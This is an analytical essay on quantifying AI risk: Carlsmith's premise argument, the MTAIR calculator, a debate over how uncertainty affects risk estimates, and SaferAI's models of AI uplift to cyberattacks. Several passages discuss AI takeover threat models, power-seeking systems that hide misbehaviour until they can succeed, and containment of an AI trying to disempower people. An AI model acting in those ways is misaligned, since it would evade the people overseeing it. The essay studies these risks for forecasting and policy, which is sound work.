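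One of Yudkowsky's examples is a six-stage argument by the statistician Nate Silver that Donald Trump was unlikely to win the 2016 Republican nomination. A candidate who gets through the first stages probably has some strength that will help in later ones, so the later probabilities should be high. Similarly, if the first few premises of Carlsmith's argument come true, whatever made them true may make the rest likely.

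People may misjudge the probability of a later premise if they estimate it without imagining that the earlier ones are true. Suppose that institutions are competent in half of the futures that satisfy Carlsmith's first three premises. In that half, high-impact failures have a probability of 0.4, and a failure leads to disempowerment with a probability of 0.1. In the other half, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The plain averages are 0.65 and 0.40, the same as Carlsmith's numbers. But high-impact failures happen mostly where institutions are incompetent, so the correct probability of disempowerment given such a failure is 0.52, and the product of all six probabilities is 6.6 percent. An estimator who used the plain average of 0.40 would get 5.1 percent, which is about a fifth too low.

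Carlsmith acknowledges the problem in his report and also tried a version with three premises. He gave 65 percent to timelines, 35 percent to alignment difficulty and 20 percent to a catastrophic loss of power, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he already knew the six-premise version and its result. Soares did get a lower estimate with more premises, 69 percent with six compared with 77 percent with three, even though he had the fallacy in mind and gave two of the six premises 100 percent. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65 percent is also well above the 44 percent that his premises imply, but a direct estimate can include routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

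Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. To estimate the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, one should multiply several small probabilities. Merging the steps would hide how much the claim requires. In his view, a good argument has as many steps as its subject does, and any hidden factor that links several steps should become a premise itself. In the Trump example, that premise would have been that he is a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith thinks his own argument needs at least three steps: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also doubts that most of the risk comes from routes outside his six premises.

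In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the method as a forecasting tool. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics (preserving the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answers that he wanted cryonics to work, and that before he built the model he decided how high the probability had to be. He thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of overlooking what could go wrong with a plan.

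The objection is a good reason to suspect that 5 percent is too low, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Soares gets 77 percent mainly because he disagrees with Carlsmith about AI. He thinks alignment is very hard and that people would respond badly, and neither view depends on how many steps the argument has. He also argues that survival, not catastrophe, is the outcome that requires many things to happen, and counting premises can't show whether he is right.

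### When one intervention moves several premises

Carlsmith doesn't discuss which interventions are available or how they compare, so an analyst has to supply both. The obvious method is to change the probability of one premise and multiply again. If alignment research halves the alignment premise from 0.40 to 0.20, the total falls from 5.1 to 2.6 percent, a cut of about 260 basis points. The same halving removes about 20 basis points with Garfinkel's numbers and about 2,200 with the product of Kokotajlo's, so the cost per basis point of the same research differs more than a hundredfold between the two reviewers.

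But the later premises are conditional on alignment being hard, and the research changes which futures meet that condition. It would probably succeed first where alignment is only moderately hard. Suppose that Carlsmith's 0.40 consists of two equally likely cases. In the moderate case the chance that misalignment leads to high-impact failures and then disempowerment is 0.12, and in the severe case it is 0.40. The average is 0.26, which matches his 0.65 × 0.40. If the research solves only the moderate case, the total is

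0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.040, or 4 percent.

The alignment premise has halved, but the risk has fallen by less than a quarter.

Better alignment methods could also help in futures where the problem remains. Carlsmith worries that when methods make a system more expensive or less capable, the cautious developers who use them fall behind, including those who want to use safe AI to defend against unsafe AI. Methods with smaller drawbacks would give defenders more safe systems. If, in addition to the halving, this lowered the probability of the failure premise to 0.55 and of the disempowerment premise to 0.35, the total would be 1.9 percent.

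People may also respond by taking more risks. A training method that removes visible misbehaviour might leave a system that seeks power only when it can succeed. Developers would trust it more and give it more important work. There would also be fewer small failures to serve as warnings, which Carlsmith partly relies on when he gives a 35 percent chance that high-impact failures don't happen. If the probability of the failure premise rose to 0.8 and that of the disempowerment premise to 0.6, the total would be 4.7 percent, eliminating nearly all the benefit of the halving.

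In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that how easy alignment is seems mostly unrelated to how well society responds. This makes it more reasonable to hold the later premises fixed when estimating the risk. It matters less for valuing research, because reducing the technical difficulty of alignment can still change what developers deploy, even if that difficulty is unrelated to the quality of institutions.

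A policy can also affect several premises at once. Suppose a reform in the earlier example raises the share of futures with competent institutions from half to three-quarters. The total risk falls from 6.6 to 3.7 percent. An analyst who counts only the effect on high-impact failures would get 5.3 percent and miss more than half of the benefit.

Carlsmith's two versions of the argument can even disagree about a policy. In the short version he lowers the alignment premise to 35 percent because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and with weak incentives fewer unsafe systems would look worth deploying. Together with his 80 percent for incentives and 40 percent for alignment difficulty, this implies that the alignment premise has a probability of only 15 percent where incentives are weak:

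0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.

Suppose liability rules halve the probability of strong incentives to 0.40. The six-premise product also halves, falling by 2.6 percentage points. In the short version, the alignment premise falls only to 0.25, because futures with weak incentives still carry some risk. If the last premise stays at 20 percent, the total falls from 4.6 to 3.3 percent, a cut of 1.3 points. The policy therefore reduces risk by twice as many points in the six-premise version, even though the two versions give almost the same risk without it.

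To value an intervention properly, an analyst would need a second probability for every premise it might affect, assuming it goes ahead. The reviewers and superforecasters gave only one set of probabilities, and nobody asked them about a particular research programme or law.

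## The MTAIR models and the effect of uncertainty about the inputs

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, aimed to map the disagreements behind estimates like Carlsmith's and turn the map into a model that could inform decisions. It produced a large map of disputed questions and, in 2023, an interactive calculator based on Carlsmith's six premises. The team also used the calculator to respond to a claim that accounting for uncertainty about a model's inputs should lower the estimated risk.

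### The map of disputed questions

The map extends Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of disagreements about AI safety. The map's threshold is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. The team regards HLMI as a precursor and likely cause of transformative AI.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the map, which starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI. These bear on how people might build HLMI and how fast its abilities would grow. Another part covers whether training will produce mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that pursue their own objectives. The map ends with ways things could go wrong, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a gradual loss of control.

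The connections in the MTAIR models help to locate disagreements. For example, whether HLMI would act on goals affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors, which affects the chance of a very fast takeoff and so the chance of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe may therefore find that they disagree about whether HLMI would act on goals.

An arrow on the map means that learning about one variable changes the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. An analyst would therefore have to work out which arrows are causal before using the map to value a policy. For example, if reports of accidents are evidence of misalignment, a law that stopped companies from publishing them would remove the evidence without making any system safer.

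The map does include safety research. One example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal in which a person works with several copies of an AI system and a new system learns to imitate the result. The map counts this research as successful if it meets three conditions:

- researchers finish before someone builds an unaligned HLMI,
- the resulting systems can compete on cost and ability, and
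- a system that did perfectly on the training objective would be aligned.

Investment affects when the research finishes, so a funder could in principle enter a grant as added investment. But the team called this part of the map a work in progress. They didn't know how to represent research that only partly succeeds, and they often couldn't tell how a research programme was supposed to reduce risk. The map also left out the possibility that people agree never to build HLMI.

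### The Analytica calculator

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents the calculator, an influence diagram of about 150 objects built in the modelling software Analytica. Users enter a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises or choose the answers of one or more of his reviewers, and the calculator multiplies them. It can also replace each probability with a distribution to show how much the reviewers disagree. The team calls this second-order uncertainty "meta-uncertainty".

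The distributions are logit-normal. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 1.39 and 0.2 becomes −1.39. For each premise, the calculator finds the variance of the reviewers' logits, draws values from a normal distribution with that variance, and converts them back into probabilities, which keeps them between 0 and 1. Users can centre the distribution on the reviewers' median or on anyone's answer, including their own. If three reviewers answered 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the standard deviation of their logits would be 1.39, and 95 percent of the draws from a distribution centred on their median would lie between 0.06 and 0.94.

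With the reviewers' medians and spread as inputs, about half of the distribution for total risk lies below 1 percent, and about 5 percent lies above 27 percent. This doesn't match the reviewers' own totals very well, since three of the twelve who published totals (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares) gave at least 30 percent. The calculator draws the six answers independently, so it rarely combines six pessimistic ones, but someone who is pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about the others.

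### Weighing outside views

Carlsmith's argument is an inside view because it works through the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. An outside view is based on how similar predictions or events have turned out. The team included outside views because a detailed model can be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. They discuss five classes of comparison.

| Comparison | Argument | Effect on the estimate |
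|---|---|---|
| New species | Humans displaced less intelligent animals, and AI could displace humans | Raises it |
| Arguments about existential risk | Past predictions of catastrophe have not always come true, and forecasters tend to underestimate how people respond to warnings | Lowers it |
| The most important century | Permanent, dramatic change is very rare, but growth is now too fast to last | Could do either |
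| Futurism | Forecasts made without feedback may be unreliable | Mostly lowers it |
| Transformative technology | People often overestimate how much a technology will change, and have done so with AI | Lowers it |

Users estimate the risk these considerations alone imply, then decide how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's argument. If his 5 percent gets a weight of 3 and an outside view of 1 percent gets a weight of 1, the ordinary weighted average is 4 percent. With equal weights, it is 3 percent.

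The weights also affect the calculated value of interventions. If a research programme halves the inside estimate to 2.5 percent, the combined estimate falls by 1.9 percentage points with weights of 3 to 1 and by 1.25 points with equal weights. The outside estimate stays at 1 percent because it doesn't rest on any premise that the research could change. Weighting therefore reduces the calculated benefit of every intervention on Carlsmith's premises by the same fraction. This doesn't change the ranking of these interventions, but it could make all of them look worse than spending on something else.

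Some discount seems reasonable, since research aimed at a premise may achieve little if the whole argument is mistaken. But some risk remains even on the outside view, and good research might reduce that too, so an analyst would have to estimate that effect separately. The discount could also involve double counting, because several of the comparisons reflect much the same doubt about predictions.

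### The claim that uncertainty lowers the risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Bates posted under the pseudonym Froolow, argued that people had overestimated the risk by ignoring uncertainty about the inputs. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps without the 2070 deadline. Then, 5,000 times, a simulation picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the answers. Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 percent.

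The results cluster near zero because a low answer changes a product more than a high one does. Six answers of 60 percent multiply to 4.7 percent. If one of them falls to 20 percent and another rises to 100 percent, the average answer is still 60 percent, but the product drops to 2.6 percent.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there should apparently be so many. Suppose a coin toss decided whether our galaxy has 10 billion other civilisations or none. The average would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50 percent chance that we are alone. Point estimates leave out that chance, so including the uncertainty makes it less surprising that we see no other civilisations.

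The MTAIR team replied that the AI question has a different form from Fermi's. Fermi's question depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, while the AI question depends on the mean of its distribution. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3 percent or 33 percent, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 18 percent. Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't lower the mean unless it also changes the inputs' averages or makes the inputs negatively correlated.

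Bates's 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of odds across the simulations, found by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks is about 9.6 percent, six times as high. Bates presented the simulations as different worlds that we might be living in, and the chance of catastrophe across possible worlds is the ordinary mean, weighted by how likely each world is. There are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds for a different task, combining several people's forecasts of one event, and it has done well in tests of that kind.

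### Why the median falls and the mean doesn't

The difference is easy to see with two premises. If both have a probability of exactly 0.5, the risk is 0.25. Now suppose that each probability is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, and that the two are independent. The product has four equally likely values:

0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64.

The median is 0.16, well below the original 0.25. The mean is still 0.25 because the rare value of 0.64 offsets the three low ones.

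The general rule for two uncertain quantities x and y is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y).

Here E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, 0.5 × 0.5, however uncertain each one is.

The calculator shows the same pattern with all six premises. The team kept Carlsmith's numbers as the medians and gradually increased the spread of each premise by the same amount. The median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean fell only slightly. The slight fall happened because they kept each premise's median fixed. Widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 0.5, which lowers the mean of a likely premise such as Carlsmith's 0.95. When they fixed each premise's mean instead, the mean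 risk didn't move. That is the better choice for a modeller who wants to add uncertainty without also changing the average estimate, since extremely wide distributions around fixed medians would eventually pull the total down to 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. (The match with Bates's figure is a coincidence.)

Using the median can lead a funder to a bad decision. Suppose avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 billion dollars, and a programme costing 2 billion would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is. In the two-premise example, the expected cut is 2.5 percentage points. That is worth 2.5 billion dollars, more than the programme costs, so the funder should support it. A funder who used the median risk of 16 percent would value the programme at 1.6 billion and turn it down.

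The spread still matters if the funder can learn more before deciding. The programme is worth its cost only when the risk is 64 percent, where it gains 6.4 billion dollars, or 4.4 billion after its cost. A funder who knew the true probabilities would pay for it only in that case, which has a probability of 0.25, so the average net gain would be 0.25 × 4.4 billion, or 1.1 billion dollars. Without that knowledge the average net gain is 0.5 billion, so the knowledge is worth 0.6 billion.

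This supports the advice in Bates's essay that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6 percent figure. Bates thinks the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them.

### Correlated premises

The mean stays the same only if the uncertain premises are independent. Suppose the two premises in the example are perfectly correlated, so both are 0.2 or both are 0.8. Their product is then 0.04 or 0.64, with a mean of 0.34. The increase over 0.25 equals the covariance, 0.09. Shared uncertainty therefore raises the estimated risk, which is the opposite of Bates's claim.

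Bates's own survey suggests the correlation is substantial. When each respondent's answers stay together, the mean total risk is about 17 percent, compared with 9.6 percent when the simulation mixes answers from different people. Missing answers may explain part of the gap. Bates accepted that the method is very sensitive to correlation and estimated that this might roughly halve the result.

But respondents' answers could be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Perhaps some people are pessimistic about everything, or tend to give high numbers in surveys. A modeller who treats these habits as evidence about the world will overstate the covariance, but mixing the answers at random discards any real connection, such as the possibility that a fast takeoff would make systems harder to align and to contain. The MTAIR team doubted that the true covariances are zero, but their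 calculator doesn't include any.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a similar problem for models in which several layers of protection guard humanity against catastrophe. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour either outcome at each layer should expect more risk than a simple calculation gives, because of how the layers are related.

Correlation between the premises can also change the value of an intervention, depending on how the intervention enters the model. If a programme halves the first premise, whatever its value, the mean risk falls by 12.5 percentage points when the premises are independent and by 17 points when they are perfectly correlated. If the programme instead subtracts 0.1 from the first premise, the mean risk falls by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 points, in both cases. Modellers often describe effects as percentages without saying whether they mean a proportional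 or an absolute reduction, and when premises are correlated, this choice affects how interventions rank.

### When survival needs several things to go right

In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe requires six things to happen. Other writers think that catastrophe is the default and that several things must go right to prevent it. With that structure, uncertainty raises the median risk instead of lowering it.

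Suppose that survival needs both a solution to alignment and international coordination, and that the probability of each is independently and equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The chance of survival has the same four values as before, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.96, 0.84, 0.84 or 0.36. Its mean is 0.75, the same as if both probabilities were 0.5, but its median is 0.84, so someone who relied on medians would conclude that uncertainty raises the risk. Correlation also has the opposite effect from before. If the two probabilities are perfectly correlated, the mean chance of survival rises to 0.34 and the risk falls to 0.66.

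This reversal requires a different view of how catastrophes happen, not just reworded premises. If Carlsmith had written each premise as a negative, such as "developers will not have strong incentives to build these systems", catastrophe would still require the same six events, so the mean and median would stay the same.

The MTAIR team thinks modellers should be uncertain about which view is right. A list of conditions for survival may be too demanding, because people have come through earlier threats without a complete plan. But Soares argues that many groups are trying to build advanced AI and any of them could cause a catastrophe, so someone would have to build a safe system and quickly use it to end the danger. The team suggested comparing Carlsmith's model with one in which success depends on technical alignment, careful deployment decisions and coordination, but the 2023 calculator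 contains only Carlsmith's.

How interventions combine depends heavily on whether, in the model, catastrophe requires two failures or survival requires two successes. In the first case, lowering the probability of one failure from 0.8 to 0.2 removes 48 percentage points of risk if the other failure has a probability of 0.8, but only 12 points if it has a probability of 0.2. Progress on one problem therefore makes work on the other less valuable. In the second case, raising the chance of solving alignment from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 48 points to the chance of survival if the chance of successful coordination is 0.8, but only 12 points if it is 0.2. Progress on coordination then makes alignment research more valuable, and a funder might do best to support both.

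### Problems with the premises

A member of the team later held a workshop on the calculator with fellows from PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, and posted a summary below *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Several of the problems it describes concern what the premises mean.

The participants found it awkward to treat a trillion dollars of damage as a step on the way to disempowerment, because AI systems might gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand it over willingly, with no large disaster first. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence would count towards the trillion.

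Participants had a different difficulty with the alignment premise. Even if alignment is hard, some careful developers might succeed, and their systems could help defend against misaligned ones. Estimating the chance of high-impact failures therefore requires averaging over futures with aligned defenders, futures in which earlier accidents led to a strong response, and futures in which a misaligned system appears too suddenly for anyone to respond. Some participants wanted to split the premise into the chance that developers build misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment would affect decisions about deployment. That change would help an analyst value better tests for misalignment, which have no obvious place among the six premises.

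The participants considered "advanced capability" too vague and preferred specific skills such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which AI systems gain abilities could also matter. If systems understand their strategic situation before they can plan well, their early attempts at manipulation may be easy to detect and serve as warnings. If dangerous skills come first, a system with little understanding of the world might still design and release a biological weapon.

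Definitions also complicate the timelines premise. Most available forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a system could meet some definitions of AGI while lacking the planning and strategic awareness of Carlsmith's APS systems. The participants didn't think that AGI forecasts could easily supply probabilities for APS systems.

On the outside view, they recommended equal weights, which gives outside considerations more weight than the calculator's default setting does. One of their reasons was that financial markets hadn't reacted as if transformative AI were near. But they thought that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, because it makes survival look easy, and that it leaves out catastrophes caused by rapid social or technological change without any power-seeking system. Some of these criticisms imply a lower risk estimate and others a higher one, and the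 summary doesn't estimate their combined effect.

### What the project computed about policies

The MTAIR team originally planned to map the disputed questions, then collect probabilities from experts and use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the chance that a given safety approach would prevent a catastrophe. They also hoped to show how the value of an alignment strategy would change if, say, computer hardware improved faster than expected. The 2022 report describes initial software that could take in such numbers to support planning and decisions. But *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* treats collecting expert judgments as related but separate work, and is mainly a request for readers' advice on how to proceed.

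The 2023 team named "estimating the value of mitigation policies" as an advantage of their approach. Their example of success was a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off the coast of Santa Barbara, in which a model let organisations compare specific options and helped 20 of 22 agree on one plan. The AI calculator has no policy options, costs or estimates of what a policy would do. It calculates the probability of catastrophe from the premises and the outside views. A user who thinks a policy would lower the alignment premise from 0.4 to 0.3 can enter the new number and see the new total, but the calculator does not help them decide whether 0.3 is right.

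*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks. Meyer reports that this takes minutes instead of weeks and presents the networks as a way to evaluate policies, but describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary. Even a perfect extraction could recover only what is in the text, and Carlsmith didn't estimate how any policy would change the probabilities of his premises.

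## SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. The models estimate expected yearly losses in dollars, not the probability of an existential catastrophe. Cyberattacks are common, so the modellers had some data on the damage without AI and could concentrate on what they call uplift, the increase in attackers' success, speed or numbers that AI assistance causes.

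Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
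5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems with particular scores.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI thinks the method would also work for biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

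### Scenarios and the harm without AI

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations. SaferAI favoured attacks that were already common, that the attacker could realistically carry out, and that AI would probably make easier. It ranked attackers using the research organisation RAND's scale, which runs from OC1 (amateurs with a budget of up to 1,000 dollars) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

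Every model has the same basic form:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The team calculated the probability that an attack succeeds by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the one before it. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every included step does.

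The team estimated the harm from cyberattacks without AI using crime statistics, reports from security companies and past cases, and had a specialist review each model. These data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. To test the reviews, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three falsified probabilities.

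Preferring common attacks makes the first estimates easier but leaves out some of the attacks people fear most. If nobody carries out a kind of attack today, its baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The modeller would have to estimate the number of future attackers from scratch.

### From benchmark scores to distributions

SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward. For each factor, experts considered about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimated the factor's value for each task, assuming that attackers had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve that task but none harder.

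This question has the advantage of also covering AI systems that don't exist yet. A controlled study of attackers with and without AI would be better evidence, but it would be expensive, apply only to the systems studied, and couldn't include attackers such as state spies. The question's disadvantage is that some steps have little to do with the benchmarks. Experts found it hard to say whether an AI system that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

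The team collected experts' estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Experts first work alone. For every factor and capability level, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop and give a second and final set of estimates.

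SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses in each round, one for each of ten factors at each of five capability levels, along with ranges and reasons. A model can take up to a month of part-time work, so the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time without AI.

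The team fits a distribution to each expert's answer. For probabilities, this is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.4, and the expert is 83 percent confident that the true value lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 4 fits well, because it peaks at 0.4 and has 83 percent of its area between those bounds. Its mean is 3/7, or about 0.43, because the expert's range extends further above the best guess than below it. Multiplying five steps at 0.4 gives 1.0 percent, while using the mean of 3/7 gives 1.4 percent, so multiplying best guesses would underestimate the expected risk.

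Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these the team uses a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. If it peaks at m, its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. This keeps each expert's answers together, unlike the MTAIR calculator, which drew each premise separately. The models still leave out some connections, such as the one between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although more criminals would probably try an attack that succeeded more often.

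### Ransomware against small firms

In the scenario the human experts studied, the attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with around $1 million in resources. Their targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. A group steals a firm's data, locks its files, and demands a ransom, which averages about $100,000.

The experts' discussion started from a figure of 200 such groups. The table combines that figure with invented values for everything else to show how the model calculates yearly damage from the number of attackers.

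| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 280 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 55 | 1.1 | 7% |
| Probability of success | 2% | 4% | 2 | 53% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $370 million | 3.7 | |

Small improvements at each step could account for the doubled probability of success. An attack with six steps that each succeed 52 percent of the time succeeds about 2 percent of the time. If AI raised each step's probability to 58.5 percent, the attack would succeed about 4 percent of the time.

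The last column shows each factor's share of the increase, calculated with SaferAI's method. Because the factors multiply, the team compares the logarithms of their multipliers, so that the shares add up to 100 percent. The shares are largest for the factors where AI helps attackers most, but a defence that reduces another factor may work just as well. For example, cutting the number of attempts by a tenth lowers the harm as much as cutting the probability of success by a tenth, even though attempts account for only 7 percent of the increase.

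The experts disagreed about most of these factors. Some thought that AI would bring in new groups, while others replied that the main barriers to entry are money and reputation, which AI doesn't provide. AI could allow more attempts by automating much of the slow technical work, but more attempts might attract the police. Several experts expected AI to help the weaker groups most. That would raise the average success rate, but damage might rise by less, since the weaker groups may carry out fewer of the attacks. Sceptics doubted that AI would increase ransoms much, because groups already ask for what they think a firm can afford.

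### Results across the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared the harm without AI to the harm with AI at two levels of capability. The first level represented the best AI systems of October 2025, and the second represented a system that could solve all the benchmark tasks the team used.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Higher (the largest increase) |
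| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Overloading a firm's online services | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small electric utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large electric utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage against a defence contractor | OC5 | Lower |

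The estimated harm was again much higher with the more capable system than with the AI of October 2025. But the models show no clear tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

The two decreases are odd, since attackers could choose not to use AI that hinders them. Part of the explanation is that language models supplied the estimates for these scenarios, and their estimates allowed for the possibility that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest comes from the shapes of the distributions. The estimates without AI often had a long upper tail, which the language models tended to replace with a narrower, more symmetrical range. Suppose the fitted number of attackers without AI runs from 50 to 900, with a most likely number of 100 and a mean of 225. If the estimate with AI raises the most likely number to 120 but has a range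 of 80 to 160, the mean falls to 120. The model then shows a decrease of almost half, even though the most likely number rose.

An error like this would also distort the estimated value of an intervention. If a model wrongly shows that AI lowers the harm from espionage, a safeguard that keeps AI away from spies will appear to raise that harm.

No single factor drives the increase in every scenario, but the number of attempts is never the largest driver. The estimators said this was because more attacks would risk attracting the police and require infrastructure that attackers lack. AI raises the chance of success most at five steps of an attack: getting into a network, running malicious code, gaining higher permissions, moving to other machines, and causing the final damage. This varies by scenario, and in some the chance of getting in falls. The team also looked for signs that AI would let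 criminals move on to larger targets, and found little evidence of this for ransomware. For electric utilities, AI increased the number of attackers more at large utilities but the number of successful attacks more at small ones.

In nearly every scenario, uncertainty about total harm grows with the AI's capability. All four factors contribute similarly to this uncertainty, so research on any one of them would leave most of it unresolved. The distributions may also understate how high the harm could be, because experts gave ranges for average values, and people find it hard to account for rare, extremely costly attacks when they estimate an average.

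The estimates assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI without restrictions and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Eight of the nine models rely on uplift estimates from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team gave it five invented profiles of security experts with different backgrounds and ways of thinking, and asked it to estimate each factor as each expert would. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

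The language model's estimates can be compared with those of human experts only in the ransomware scenario for small firms. Its probabilities differed from the experts' by 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities were often much lower, by as much as 70 percent. Because the estimates are multiplied together, halving those for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage would reduce the total to an eighth. The human experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in harm than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

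It isn't obvious which estimate is better. The human average lay above the middle half of the results, so a few very high values had a large influence on it. If eight experts think AI will double the harm and a ninth thinks it will multiply it by 50, the average multiplier is 7.3. The mean is still the right quantity for expected harm, as the two-premise example for MTAIR showed, but with nine experts it can depend mostly on one person's judgment. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert put a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every capability level.

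The language model also made errors, sometimes estimating less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although its instructions stated that the AI system could solve both. Its five profiles agreed with each other more than the nine people did, but this may only be because the profiles came from one model and so weren't independent. Murray and colleagues found that the model's estimates hardly changed when they switched from one benchmark to the other, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

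The language model's errors are larger for quantities than for probabilities, so it probably underestimates some scenarios more than others, which could change the ranking of the nine increases. That could mislead a defender who used the models to choose between protecting small firms and protecting electric utilities. The team has checked the pattern of errors in only one scenario.

### How the indicators have aged

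To estimate present harm, SaferAI had to convert real benchmark scores into a hardest solvable task, which was awkward because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best system with published results had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks of all the tasks, starting from the easiest, for as long as the total stayed within 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would have exceeded the limit, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had solved only two of those, and the other three tasks it solved were much harder.

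Scores also rise quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. The BountyBench results were already out of date when SaferAI used them, and the team thought it had probably underestimated the uplift as a result.

Models saturate the easier tasks in a benchmark first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99 percent of the Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team less than 21 minutes, but only 14 percent of those that had taken more than 90 minutes.

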